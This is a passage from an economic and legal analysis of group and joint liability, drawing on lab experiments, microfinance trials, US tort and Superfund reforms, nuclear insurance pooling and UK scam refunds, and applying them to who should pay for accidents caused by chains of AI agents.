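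Taxi passengers similarly hire a stranger for a few minutes, and they owe nothing if the driver hits somebody. Sykes finds this rule less obviously right than it looks, since passengers could learn from an inexpensive window sticker which drivers carry insurance. The stronger objection to holding passengers liable is the legal expense, because each passenger would have to mount a defence and then pursue the driver. An Agent Card could carry proof of insurance in the same way, and Y could set its assistant to reject any card without it. Y is also better placed than a passenger to handle the lawsuits, because it makes such hires routinely.

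Insurance would not help with two agents that are safe alone but dangerous together. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another has committed, and under a negligence standard, perhaps neither operator has committed one. Kraakman discusses a proposal by the economists Polinsky and Shavell to make a firm strictly liable for harm from its operations, whether or not any employee was negligent. Applied to Y, that rule would cover this case. Although Y did not choose the particular combination, it chose to let its assistant pick partners freely, and it could have limited the assistant to agents that Y had already tested with it.

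## Experiments on group penalties

The economic models predict that a group penalty can make people more careful if they can watch one another, can easily punish carelessness and cannot cancel the arrangement afterwards. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction with students in laboratories and with borrowers who had small loans in the Philippines and Mongolia. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments gave group members very different amounts of information and control.

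### Fining three students for what one did

Much of the laboratory work uses a public goods game, in which each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a shared fund. Contributions make the group as a whole richer, but each member earns most by keeping the money and sharing in what the others put in. Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, had 108 Columbia University students play this game in groups of three. Each of the 15 rounds had up to three stages:

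1. Each student received 20 tokens, worth a dollar, and chose how many to contribute. Every token in the fund paid half a token to each of the three members.
2. With a probability of one in three, a computer checked whether everyone had contributed at least 11 tokens. In some groups, only a student who had contributed less lost 7 tokens. In others, all three members lost 7 tokens if any of them had contributed less.
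3. In about half the groups, students could then punish one another, paying one token to take two from another member.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Fine on the offender | Fine on the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Members cannot punish one another | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Members can punish one another | 11.4 | 10.0 |

Chapkovski reports that the gap in the bottom row is statistically significant. However, the test seems to treat 855 choices as independent, although they came from only 57 students in 19 groups. In a regression that accounts for repeated choices by the same student, the overall difference between the two fines is not significant. The safer conclusion is that fining everyone worked no better than fining the offender.

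The fines were also weak. A student who contributed 11 tokens instead of none got 5.5 back, so complying cost 5.5 tokens, while the expected fine was a third of 7, or about 2.3. The other members could have made up the difference, since one of them could pay two tokens to take four from the offender. The experiment also tested group fines where they were least useful, because the computer could identify exactly who had broken the rule. The usual reason for penalising a group is that the authority doesn't know who did.

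In a survey afterwards, most of the students called group fines unfair, and those who thought their rule was fair tended to contribute more. Chapkovski believes this sense of unfairness explains the poor results. The students may also have judged the rule by how well their own group did under it.

People can cooperate under a rule they consider unfair. Chapkovski describes an experiment by Fatas, Morales and Ubeda that resembles the lottery among five companies discussed earlier. If a group contributed too little, one randomly chosen member lost their share of the fund. Participants disliked the procedure but cooperated significantly more. The chance of a loss rose with the number of offenders, so participants had a stronger reason to comply when they expected others not to.

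### Penalties that a group accepts in advance

Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, studied groups whose members could not be sure who had failed to contribute. In the main experiment, 316 people played 50 rounds in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens per round and could contribute all or nothing, and each contribution paid 10 tokens to every member. Everyone then learned the exact total contributed, but each report of what another member had done was wrong 40% of the time. Companies could be in a similar position after a data leak if they know that the data got out but have only incomplete logs.

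| Rule | Groups | Share contributing in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 8 | 34% |
| Members may punish individuals after seeing the reports | 12 | 29% |
| A randomly drawn member decides afterwards whether to punish everyone | 13 | 30% |
| Members commit in advance to punishing individuals, depending on the reports | 23 | 50% |
| Group can commit in advance to punishing everyone if anyone fails to contribute | 23 | 62% or 66%, depending on the analysis |

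The group penalty took 20 tokens from each member. If the group has committed to the penalty and the other three members contribute, the fourth earns 40 tokens by contributing and 30 by holding back (50 minus the penalty). But if another member holds back, the penalty applies whatever the fourth does, and contributing leaves the fourth 10 tokens worse off than holding back would. The rule therefore works only if members trust one another to comply.

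That trust took time to develop. Over the first 25 rounds, people who could commit to the group penalty earned about four tokens less per round than people in groups with no punishment. In the last ten rounds they earned about three tokens more, although the evidence for that gain is weak.

Before each round, every member voted on whether to have the group penalty, and the computer applied one randomly chosen vote. This lets researchers compare groups that supported the penalty equally but differed, by chance, in whether they got it.

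| Members in favour | Share contributing with the rule | Share contributing without it |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 55% | 44% |
| Two of four | 76% | 43% |
| Three of four | 92% | 56% |

With only one supporter, the difference could easily be due to chance. With two or three, it was large, so the penalty did not need everyone's consent. But people voted for it only about 46% of the time, even though full cooperation would have doubled their earnings from the game.

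Committing to the punishment in advance seems to have been essential. When a member had to decide after the round whether to punish the group, contributions were no higher than with no punishment. This fits Levine and Modica's point that punishing the group after the work is done only costs it money. Automatic penalties from a court or regulator would solve that problem.

It is less clear that the members' consent mattered. Duell and colleagues did not test the same automatic penalty imposed by an outsider, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a binding decision from that of knowing the penalty beforehand. They contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter, who imposed a similar group penalty and saw contributions fall over time. The contrast suggests that consent helps, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

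The quality of information also affected which kind of penalty worked better. Because the reports were unreliable, members who had committed to punishing individuals often punished people who had contributed. By the end, punishment under this rule cost each person about five tokens a round, roughly twice as much as under the other rules. In separate sessions with more accurate reports, Duell and colleagues found that punishing individuals was enough to make people cooperate. Companies with good shared logs may therefore have little need for a group penalty.

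### Taking the guarantee away from real borrowers

Group lending makes borrowers liable for one another's debts. In *Group versus individual liability*, Giné and Karlan (2014) worked with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines, which made small loans to women who ran businesses. First loans were between 1,000 and 5,000 pesos, or about $18 to $90. The women belonged to local lending centres and divided into groups of five. If one woman failed to pay, her group was liable first, and then the whole centre.

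In the first trial, the bank randomly chose 80 of its 169 centres on the island of Leyte and ended the members' liability for one another's loans. The women still made payments at weekly meetings, and reliable borrowers could still get larger loans. The second trial covered new areas, where the bank randomly assigned 124 villages to loans with a group guarantee, loans without one, or loans whose guarantee ended after the first successful repayment.

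The table shows how many loans still had money owing 30 days after the final payment was due. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Borrowers | Average share of loans overdue | Change without the guarantee | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leyte, already borrowing before the change | 3.1% | +1.1 points | −1.1 to +3.3 |
| Leyte, joined later | 12.9% | +2.5 points | −1.0 to +6.0 |
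| New areas | 6.8% | −1.8 points | −4.5 to +0.9 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The ranges rule out a large rise in late payment among existing borrowers, but not a modest one. Existing borrowers had only about 0.1% of the money overdue after 30 days.

Women in converted centres monitored one another's loans less once the guarantee had gone, as the theory of peer monitoring predicts, but repayment did not clearly get worse. However, women with weak social ties to their centre were more likely to have trouble repaying. Converted centres also had about three more active borrowers than they would otherwise have had, compared with an average of 15, so a guarantee can evidently drive away customers who would have repaid anyway.

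The trial may understate what a strictly enforced guarantee can do. The 2009 version of Giné and Karlan's *Group versus Individual Liability* explains that the bank was already giving new loans to reliable women even when others in their group were in default. The weekly meetings also let everyone see who was behind, so shame could still encourage repayment without legal liability. No group complained about losing the guarantee, and the researchers typically saw the women clap at the announcement.

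Loan officers partly took over choosing safe borrowers. In the second trial, the bank opened centres in 63% of the villages assigned to guaranteed loans, 56% of those assigned to individual loans and 45% of those where the guarantee was temporary. Some officers told the researchers they were unwilling to lend in certain places without guarantors. The repayment figures for new areas cover only villages where the bank did lend, so they provide little evidence about the riskiest borrowers.

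### Group guarantees and collateral in Mongolia

*Group lending or individual lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with 1,148 relatively poor women in 40 Mongolian villages. The researchers randomly assigned 15 villages to group loans, 15 to individual loans and 10 to no loans. The lender, XacBank, held no public repayment meetings, which removes one complication of the Philippine trials. The women formed their own groups and decided who would borrow and for what purpose. Each group had to save 20% of the amount it wanted to borrow before it could apply.

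Repayment rates did not differ significantly between group and individual loans. But the bank had taken collateral for 91% of the individual loans, worth almost 90% of the loan on average. The trial therefore compared other borrowers' promise to repay with a claim on the borrower's own property.

A marketplace for AI agents could let a vendor either post a bond or find other firms to act as its guarantors. The bond would serve much as a medieval freeholder's land did when it took the place of a tithing. A bond would suit a vendor with money but no partners, while guarantors would suit a new vendor whose partners know its work.

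Guarantees had better results in India, where borrowers missed fewer payments after a lender switched from individual to joint liability. Giné and Karlan warn that the lender also changed the interest rate, the size of the instalments and the method of payment, so the guarantee may not have caused the improvement.

### Choosing partners and refusing bad risks

Knowing what partners are doing is not enough to make people careful. Attanasio and colleagues describe investment games that Giné and other economists ran in a Peruvian market. When borrowers knew one another's investment plans, joint liability led them to take more risk. When they could choose their partners, they took much less risk, because cautious people chose other cautious people.

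In similar games, Fischer found that borrowers with limited information took more risk under group liability because their partners would cover part of the loss. Requiring partners to approve each investment beforehand reduced this risk-taking. For a chain of agents, the equivalent would be a right to refuse a partner's agent or a risky action before the task continues. A system provider that only receives status reports after the work has begun has no such right.

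The borrowers in the Philippines had some power to remove bad risks. When the researchers asked current members why others had left, women in centres with a group guarantee were more likely than those in converted centres to report that other members had forced somebody out. In converted centres, it was more often loan officers who forced people out. Neither Chapkovski nor Duell and colleagues let players expel anyone or move to another group, so their experiments can't show what effect exclusion would have had.

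Group liability can also make careful people give up. Giné and Karlan discuss a study of microfinance borrowers after a Muslim organisation's fatwa led Muslims to default on their loans. Borrowers were more likely to default on loans from groups with more Muslim members, where they would have had to cover more of the debt. In 80% of the groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did. This resembles Kornhauser and Revesz's domino effect, in which one firm's insolvency makes care pointless for another.

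### How far students and borrowers resemble companies

The laboratory stakes were very small. Chapkovski's fine was worth 35 cents, and the students earned about $22 each, including $5 for showing up. Many of them contributed when a purely selfish player would not have. A company that focuses more strictly on costs might be less bothered by an unfair rule, but it might also be less willing to pay for safety when safety costs more than the expected penalty.

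Unlike the players, a system provider can demand an audit, write a contract that passes a loss back to a vendor, or pay a partner to run more tests. These options should make group penalties work better among companies than among strangers in a laboratory. But in both experiments, every player had the same amount of money and the same power to punish, which is rarely true of the companies in a chain.

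The laboratory experiments also did not test insolvency. Duell and colleagues gave each player an extra 10 tokens per round and did not let anyone's earnings for a round fall below zero. No player ever reached that limit, so everyone could pay the penalty in full. The borrowers were closer to small vendors with little capital than the laboratory players were, but they were also neighbours who would keep meeting after the loan ended.

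The players had 50 rounds to learn from and got a result after each one. A serious accident in an agent chain might happen once in several years, so companies would have far fewer chances to learn whether they can trust their partners. Regular safety drills or near-miss reports could provide some of the missing practice.

The biggest difference is that the players in the public goods games all earned more if everyone contributed, even without a penalty. Safety testing may mostly benefit outsiders, such as the cloud provider Z and its customers, while the companies that pay for it may gain only by avoiding liability. These companies have much less reason than the players to vote for a group penalty, and even the players voted against it more often than not.

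Companies might still agree to guarantee one another if it brought them business. A marketplace could require such a guarantee before it lists vendors' agents, and customers might pay more for guaranteed agents. Vendors would then be like the women in Leyte, who accepted the guarantee because they wanted the loans and applauded when the bank dropped it.

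## What happened when the law of joint liability changed

American law has repeatedly changed who pays for the mistakes of doctors, chemical companies and auditors, who have far more at stake than students in a laboratory. From the mid-1980s, when liability insurance was becoming expensive, many states cut back joint and several liability. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) lists 38 such reforms. Some states abolished the rule, while others kept it only for defendants with a large share of the blame. Federal law moved in a similar direction. Congress limited what auditors pay in securities cases in 1995, and the Supreme Court protected many parent companies from their subsidiaries' clean-up bills in 1998.

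### How researchers use the reforms

States changed their laws at different times, and some did not change them at all, so researchers can compare states that reformed with states that did not. Suppose preventable complications fall from 27% to 25% of births after a state drops joint liability, but rise from 26% to 27% in states that keep it. If the rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the reform reduced complications by three percentage points.

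Comparing states at a single moment is less reliable. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* reports that surgery for a torn shoulder tendon was about five percentage points more common among Medicare patients in states with joint and several liability. Those states may differ from the rest in many ways unrelated to the law.

Before-and-after comparisons can go wrong too, for example if a legislature passes a reform because accidents are already rising, or passes several reforms on the same day.

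### Fewer complications in childbirth

In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied American birth certificates from 1989 to 2001. They took a random tenth of the births in states that had changed at least one of four liability laws, about 2.4 million births. They counted a state as having reformed joint liability if a patient could collect full damages only from a defendant who bore at least half the blame. Seven states made or reversed that change during the period: Illinois, Mississippi, New Hampshire, Ohio, Tennessee, Texas and Wisconsin.

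The analysis adjusted for the county, the year, each state's trend, and facts about the mother such as her age and education. The table compares joint liability reform with caps on damages for pain and suffering. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Change after joint liability reform (percentage points) | Range | Change after a damage cap |
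|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Induced or stimulated labour | −1.8 | −3.2 to −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Preventable complications | −3.5 | −5.5 to −1.5 | +1.6 |
| Complications in births without a caesarean | −2.2 | −4.0 to −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Complications that doctors can't prevent | +0.4 | −0.2 to +0.9 | −0.4 |

About 26.5% of births involved a preventable complication, such as excessive bleeding, so a fall of 3.5 percentage points is a reduction of 13%. Complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a breech birth, did not clearly change. This pattern fits doctors taking more care better than it fits mothers becoming healthier. The reform had no clear effect on the babies' Apgar scores, which rate a newborn's condition.

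### Why protecting the hospital could make the doctor more careful

Currie and MacLeod argue that the reform of joint liability mainly moved liability from one party to another, so it may not have reduced care as most people would expect weaker liability to do. In a delivery room, the nurse usually works for the hospital, whereas the doctor does not. If the nurse is partly to blame for an injury, the hospital is liable for the nurse's share, and it usually has the most money.

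Suppose a jury sets damages at $1,000,000 and finds the doctor 70% at fault and the hospital 30%. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the whole sum from the hospital, which then has to pursue the doctor for $700,000. After the reform, the hospital owes only $300,000, and the patient has to claim the rest from the doctor.

If hospitals could always recover their money at no cost, the reform would make no difference. Currie and MacLeod assume that they can't, and write the doctor's expected liability as

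λ × (liability for the doctor's own errors) + (1 − λ) × (liability for the hospital's errors).

Under joint liability, the doctor pays only a share, λ, of the damages caused by their own errors, and the reform raises that share. If λ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, an error that adds $100,000 to expected damages costs the doctor $90,000 instead of $60,000. The doctor also pays less for mistakes by hospital staff after the reform, but that amount doesn't depend on how careful the doctor is.

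A damage cap should have the opposite effect, because it makes every error cheaper without moving the cost to anyone else. Most estimates for caps fit this prediction. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, also find that certain non-fatal failures of patient safety became more common in states that adopted caps.

In these examples, a lawsuit takes up the doctor's time, and any payment to a patient goes into a federal database that hospitals can search. The doctor rarely loses money, because insurance covers nearly all claims and the premium depends on the doctor's specialty and area, not on the doctor's own record. Joint liability reform probably worked by making the database a better guide to which doctors had been careless.

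The reform also gave hospitals a reason to improve. A hospital that is 49% to blame for a $1,000,000 injury owes $490,000, but one that is 50% to blame may owe the whole amount. Currie and MacLeod suggest that some hospitals may have changed their procedures to keep their share of the blame below 50%.

### How far to trust the result

The study covers millions of births, but only seven states changed the rule, so its results are less precise than the number of births suggests. Illinois and Ohio also introduced a damage cap on the same day as the reform, and courts struck both down as unconstitutional, so the effects of the two measures can't be separated in those states. When Currie and MacLeod tested joint liability reform without the other three laws, the fall in preventable complications shrank to 2.4 points but remained statistically significant. The fall in caesareans shrank to 0.9 points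 and could have been due to chance. The caesarean result also depends on adjusting for each state's trend.

One check relies on which cases a legal change affects. A new reform applies only to later injuries, but when a court strikes a reform down, the old rule returns even for cases already under way. A doctor who expects a reform to be struck down therefore has a reason to take less care beforehand. Preventable complications rose by about 2.5 points in the year before courts struck reforms down. This fits the theory well, but the evidence comes only from Illinois and Ohio. The theory also predicts no change in the year before a new reform begins, but the estimate for that period is too imprecise to be of much use.

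A fall in caesareans is also hard to interpret. *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform* (Cano-Urbina and Montanera, 2018) cites an older study in which 31% of malpractice claims concerned a late or missing caesarean and only 3% an unnecessary one. Doctors who fear being sued should therefore perform more caesareans. Currie and MacLeod instead assume that caesareans are profitable and risky, so doctors perform fewer when they are more accountable. The figures for complications are better evidence of care because their interpretation doesn't depend on which view is right, although they rely on what hospital staff wrote on the birth certificate.

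*Does Higher Malpractice Pressure Deter Medical Errors?* (Iizuka, 2013) supports the finding with different measures. It uses data from 1994 to 2007 on four obstetric and gynaecological procedures, and finds that preventable complications appear to fall after joint liability reform and rise after caps on punitive damages. Many of the law changes are the same, so this is only partly independent confirmation. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* looks at a wider range of treatments and estimates that liability improves care modestly at most, though it relies on reforms such as damage caps.

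### Conflicting evidence on accidental deaths

Outside medicine, the evidence is less clear. Rubin and Shepherd compared accidental death rates across states from 1981 to 2000, excluding road deaths from their main analysis. They conclude that tort reforms as a whole saved about 24,000 lives, perhaps because lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find. Joint liability reform is not among the reforms that account for that figure.

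Their estimates for joint liability reform change sign with the method:

| Analysis | Change in accidental deaths |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | +2%, not statistically significant |
| Including road deaths | +3%, statistically significant |
| Adjusting for each state's own trend | −1%, not statistically significant |
| Using state politics and the number of lawyers to predict reform | −34%, statistically significant |

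The last estimate reflects the method more than the effect of the law, since a reform of this kind could hardly prevent a third of all accidental deaths. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that death rates fell after states reformed the rule.

Death rates are a crude way to measure the effect of changing joint liability. Falls accounted for 22% of the deaths that Rubin and Shepherd studied and poisonings for 17%, and many of these accidents presumably had no defendant, let alone two. Such deaths could easily hide a real effect on accidents with several defendants. The births study has less of this problem because most of its cases involve both a doctor and a hospital.

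### Hazardous waste and companies that can't pay

The Superfund law of 1980 deals with land contaminated by hazardous waste. It can make a site's owners and operators pay for the clean-up, along with companies that transported waste there or arranged for its disposal. Liability is strict and retroactive, so a company may have to pay for waste it dumped legally decades earlier. The law can affect how carefully companies handle waste only from 1980 onwards.

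Congress did not specify in the Superfund law how several polluters should divide cleanup costs. Kornhauser and Revesz (1995) explain in *Evaluating the Effects of Alternative Superfund Liability Rules* that courts imposed joint and several liability where the harm was indivisible. Congress in effect accepted this in 1986 by giving companies a right of contribution.

Two proposals in 1994 would have used joint liability mainly as a threat. The National Commission on Superfund suggested that a company that accepted a neutral expert's estimate of its share should normally owe only that share, while companies that refused to cooperate would remain jointly liable. A tax would cover the shares of polluters who were insolvent or could not be identified. Under the Clinton administration's bill, cooperating companies would not have had to cover the shares of insolvent polluters, but they would still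 have helped to pay the shares of unidentified ones. The administration's rule would have worked much like a duty to identify the responsible agent or pay.

Heavy liability can also push dangerous work into companies that are too small to pay damages. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Most of that increase came before Superfund existed, so it reflects the growing threat of liability for long-term hazards in general.

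A large company can get similar protection from a subsidiary. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research by Lee and Bansal on 7,400 businesses owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. Only 6% of the sites did highly polluting work, and most of the worst polluters were many layers of ownership away from the parent. That pattern alone does not prove a motive, since a group may have acquired its dirtiest plants when it bought the companies that owned them.

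The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) provides a better test. Before it, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's clean-up. According to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, the Court held that a parent was liable if it managed or directed operations specifically related to pollution. A parent that only took an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs was not liable, unless there were grounds for disregarding the legal separation between the companies.

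The ruling gave parent companies new protection in regions where courts had been stricter with them, and changed less elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries' plants in the two kinds of region and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents gained protection. They attributed the rise to plants cutting pollution-control measures linked to production, by an estimated 15% to 17%, as Sussman (2019) reports in *Discussion*.

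Akey and Appel found no evidence that these plants produced more or that companies moved work between plants. The rise came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries. A parent that had expected to pay a poor subsidiary's bill had a reason to spend money on pollution control, and the decision removed much of that reason. The subsidiary had little to lose, so it did not make up for the parent's reduced care.

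The rise was modest, at 5% to 9%, so liability for clean-up was evidently only one of the reasons these companies controlled their pollution. The decision may also have discouraged parent companies from supervising their subsidiaries' waste, since it ties liability to involvement, as the control test for contractors does. An AI developer would face the same disincentive if the law made it liable for its customers' accidents only when it had reviewed their safety measures.

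### Auditors after 1995

When a company publishes false accounts and collapses, investors often sue its auditor, because the auditor still has money. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 kept joint and several liability only for defendants who knowingly broke the law. Others generally pay their own share, plus up to half as much again if another defendant can't pay. Some small investors with heavy losses can still collect in full.

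Applied to the earlier $100,000 loss, in which an insolvent tool vendor had half the responsibility, this compromise would work out as follows:

| Rule | Model developer bears | System provider bears | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Own share plus up to half as much again | $30,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share spread over solvent firms | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

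Some evidence suggests that the largest auditors became more lenient. *The Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* (Lee and Mande, 2003) found that clients of the six biggest audit firms used more of the accounting choices that raise reported profits after the Act. This evidence is weaker than that from the pollution study, which had unaffected regions for comparison. The Act applied to the whole country at once, made other changes that discouraged lawsuits, and coincided with a stock market boom, when managers had unusually strong reasons to report high profits.

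### A rich developer with many small deployers

The births study and the pollution study seem to give opposite results on whether protecting the richer party leads to more care, probably because the other party's position differed. Patients could still sue a doctor, who was insured and had a professional record to protect. A nearly insolvent subsidiary had neither enough money nor a reputation separate from its parent's, so once the parent was no longer liable, most of the liability disappeared.

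A hospital or bank that deploys an AI agent is more like the doctor. If it expects the agent's developer to pay for accidents, it may grant the agent too many permissions or fail to supervise it, and several liability could make the deployer more careful. A two-person company with $10,000 in the bank is more like the weak subsidiary. Ending joint liability would barely change its behaviour and would give the developer less reason to make up for the company's lack of care.

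The number of deployers also matters, because a developer can make all of them safer by changing one model. Suppose 1,000 small deployers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 loss, for an expected total of $1,000,000. The developer could halve the risk by spending $300,000 on a safeguard. If it pays only a 20% share of each loss, the safeguard saves it $100,000, so it has no financial reason to build one. The auditors' rule would raise the saving to at most $150,000, still less than the safeguard costs. If the developer is jointly liable and the deployers can't pay anything, the safeguard saves it $500,000 and is worth building.

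The 50% threshold that several states adopted would work badly for chains of AI agents. A developer with a fifth of the blame for each accident would never reach it, even if its model played a part in all of them. Courts look at one accident at a time, so they could miss that the same company was involved in many of them.

The comparison with *Bestfoods* fails because a developer has less control over its deployers than a parent company has over its subsidiary. A parent can order its subsidiary to install a filter and pay for it. A developer doesn't own its deployers and often can't see what they do, although it can set conditions or cut off their access. Joint liability might therefore lead a developer to improve its model, as a parent improves a plant, but it might also lead it to stop serving small customers. None of these studies measured how many careful small firms lost a supplier.

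Doctors also differ from deployers in that they need a licence and can't easily escape a bad record, whereas the owners of a failed deployer can start again under a new name. A public register of claims against the companies and people behind AI agents would make a bad record somewhat harder for deployers to escape. It would work only if claims named the party at fault. That was possible in a delivery room, where everyone had a known job, but it is much harder when several companies' agents have passed a task between them.

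## Industries in which firms pay for one another's failures

In some industries, firms pay for failures that are not their own, which avoids much of the dispute over who was at fault. If an American nuclear reactor has a serious accident, the owners of all the other reactors help to pay the damages. When a criminal tricks a British customer into sending money, the customer's bank and the bank that received the payment each pay half of the refund. These arrangements resemble frankpledge more than most liability law does, though their members are licensed companies that can usually afford to pay.

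### How reactor owners share the cost of an accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Act limits what reactor owners can owe the public for an accident and divides the cost into layers. The amounts below come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in July 2025.

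| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | All 95 reactors in the pool | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that the damages may exceed both layers | The same 95 reactors | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide further relief | No fixed amount |

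Operators pay an equal share of the second layer for each power reactor of at least 100 megawatts, according to the research service of the US Congress (CRS 2025). After an accident that caused $2.4 billion of damage, the site's insurers would pay $500 million and operators would owe $20 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident.

A company that owns only one of the 95 reactors therefore bears about 1% of the damage in the second layer, even if its own carelessness caused all of it. This is the problem Holmström's theorem describes. The prospect of losing its plant and the income from it gives the company a stronger reason to be careful.

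The pool gives reactor owners a reason to watch one another, but probably a weak one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an accident anywhere in the country using up the whole second layer were one in 1,000 each year. Each reactor's expected contribution would be $158,000 a year, about a seventh of the $1.1 million average premium for first-layer insurance at a single-reactor site.

The Act also channels liability to the operator. If a faulty valve or a contractor's mistake causes an accident, the operator's insurance and the pool cover anyone who may be liable to the public. Suppliers can still be legally liable in the United States, though in practice they do not pay the victims. International nuclear treaties generally go further and make the operator the only party that victims can sue.

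With channelling, victims don't have to find out which part failed. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families long before the lawsuits ended in 2003. But a supplier that never pays has less reason to prevent accidents, unless the operator or the regulator demands it. Channelling liability to the deployer of an AI agent would relieve the model developer of liability in the same way. It would also be riskier for victims, because a reactor operator needs a licence and $500 million of insurance, while a deployer may have neither.

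### Peer inspections after Three Mile Island

Later in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit each plant and compare it with performance standards the members helped write. According to a description of INPO published by the NRC, the industry gave it enough authority to pressure individual members, although each member remains solely responsible for running its own plant safely. INPO also directs a national training academy, as the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes, and the academy works with a board that accredits training programmes.

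Plants have improved since then. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, finds 20 years of progress in worker safety, public safety and reliability. It attributes this to the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO and the regulator's greater focus on the largest risks. These factors affected every American plant at once, so the trend can't show how much INPO contributed, let alone the pool.

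The timing suggests that shared liability did not lead the owners to inspect one another. Congress added the second layer in 1975, and the owners created INPO only after an accident four years later. The other owners paid nothing under the Act for that accident, because insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million then available in the first layer. However, a reactor could owe the pool at most about $5 million in 1979, so the episode is weak evidence of how owners would respond to the threat of owing $158 million.

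According to the description of INPO, the owners supported it because they recognised that any one utility's actions affected all the others. An accident at one utility can raise the others' contributions to the pool, but new regulations and public opposition could cost them much more. Shared reputation and the fear of regulation therefore seem to explain the inspections better than the pool does. AI developers could face a similar threat if an accident with one company's model led governments to restrict every company's models.

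### Britain's equal split of scam refunds

British payment firms share losses far more often. In an "authorised push payment" scam, a criminal persuades someone to send money, for example by posing as a bank official or selling goods that don't exist. Since October 2024, refunds for payments over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, have worked like this:

1. The victim reports the scam to the firm that sent the money.
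2. The sending firm decides whether the claim qualifies, and normally has five business days to pay.
3. It refunds up to £85,000, and may deduct up to £100.
4. The firm that received the money reimburses the sending firm for half.

The sending firm is thus a front payer. It can refuse to pay a customer who was not cautious enough, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. Neither firm can avoid paying its share by showing that it took care, so between the firms the rule works like strict liability with fixed shares.

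Under the earlier voluntary code, the sending firm usually paid the refund and the receiving firm paid nothing. Criminals often have the money sent to a "mule" account in another person's name, and the receiving firm is in the best position to spot one. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, studied what firms did once they had to pay half of each refund. Its main data came from 23 firms that handle 95% of British payments.

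Receiving firms most often reported building or buying new systems to monitor transactions and profile accounts. Some also delayed suspicious payments or hired specialist staff. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said the new rule prompted a review led by its chief executive, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. Firms that had already been refunding customers more often said the rule sped up existing plans.

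| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of all confirmed losses that firms refunded | 54% | 65% |

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams, adjusted for the season, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Firms' total spending on refunds did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. PSR (2026) gives a higher refund rate of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, but only for claims that qualified under the rule.

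### How much of the fall came from the rule

The best evidence that the rule mattered is that the firms with the most to pay improved the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest fall was 23%, and some had no fall. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often do better in the next anyway, and some of the five with the highest rates had weak controls that they might have improved without the rule.

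There was also no comparison group, because the rule covered the whole market at once. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, accepts that victims are better off but says reimbursement isn't stopping fraud. PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* takes its headline figure from the same report.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts claims by the date firms close them, while Frontier Economics counts scams by the date they happen. Many investment scams in the 2025 claims probably took place before the rule began. Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this leaves out many romance and investment scams, which can go on for months or years. The estimated fall is therefore reasonably good evidence about scams that victims discover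 quickly, but little evidence about those they discover later.

Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as international transfers, where losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics puts the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year, after firms' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in international losses, and slower scams fell as much as the others, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true effect is probably positive, since scams might have increased without the rule.

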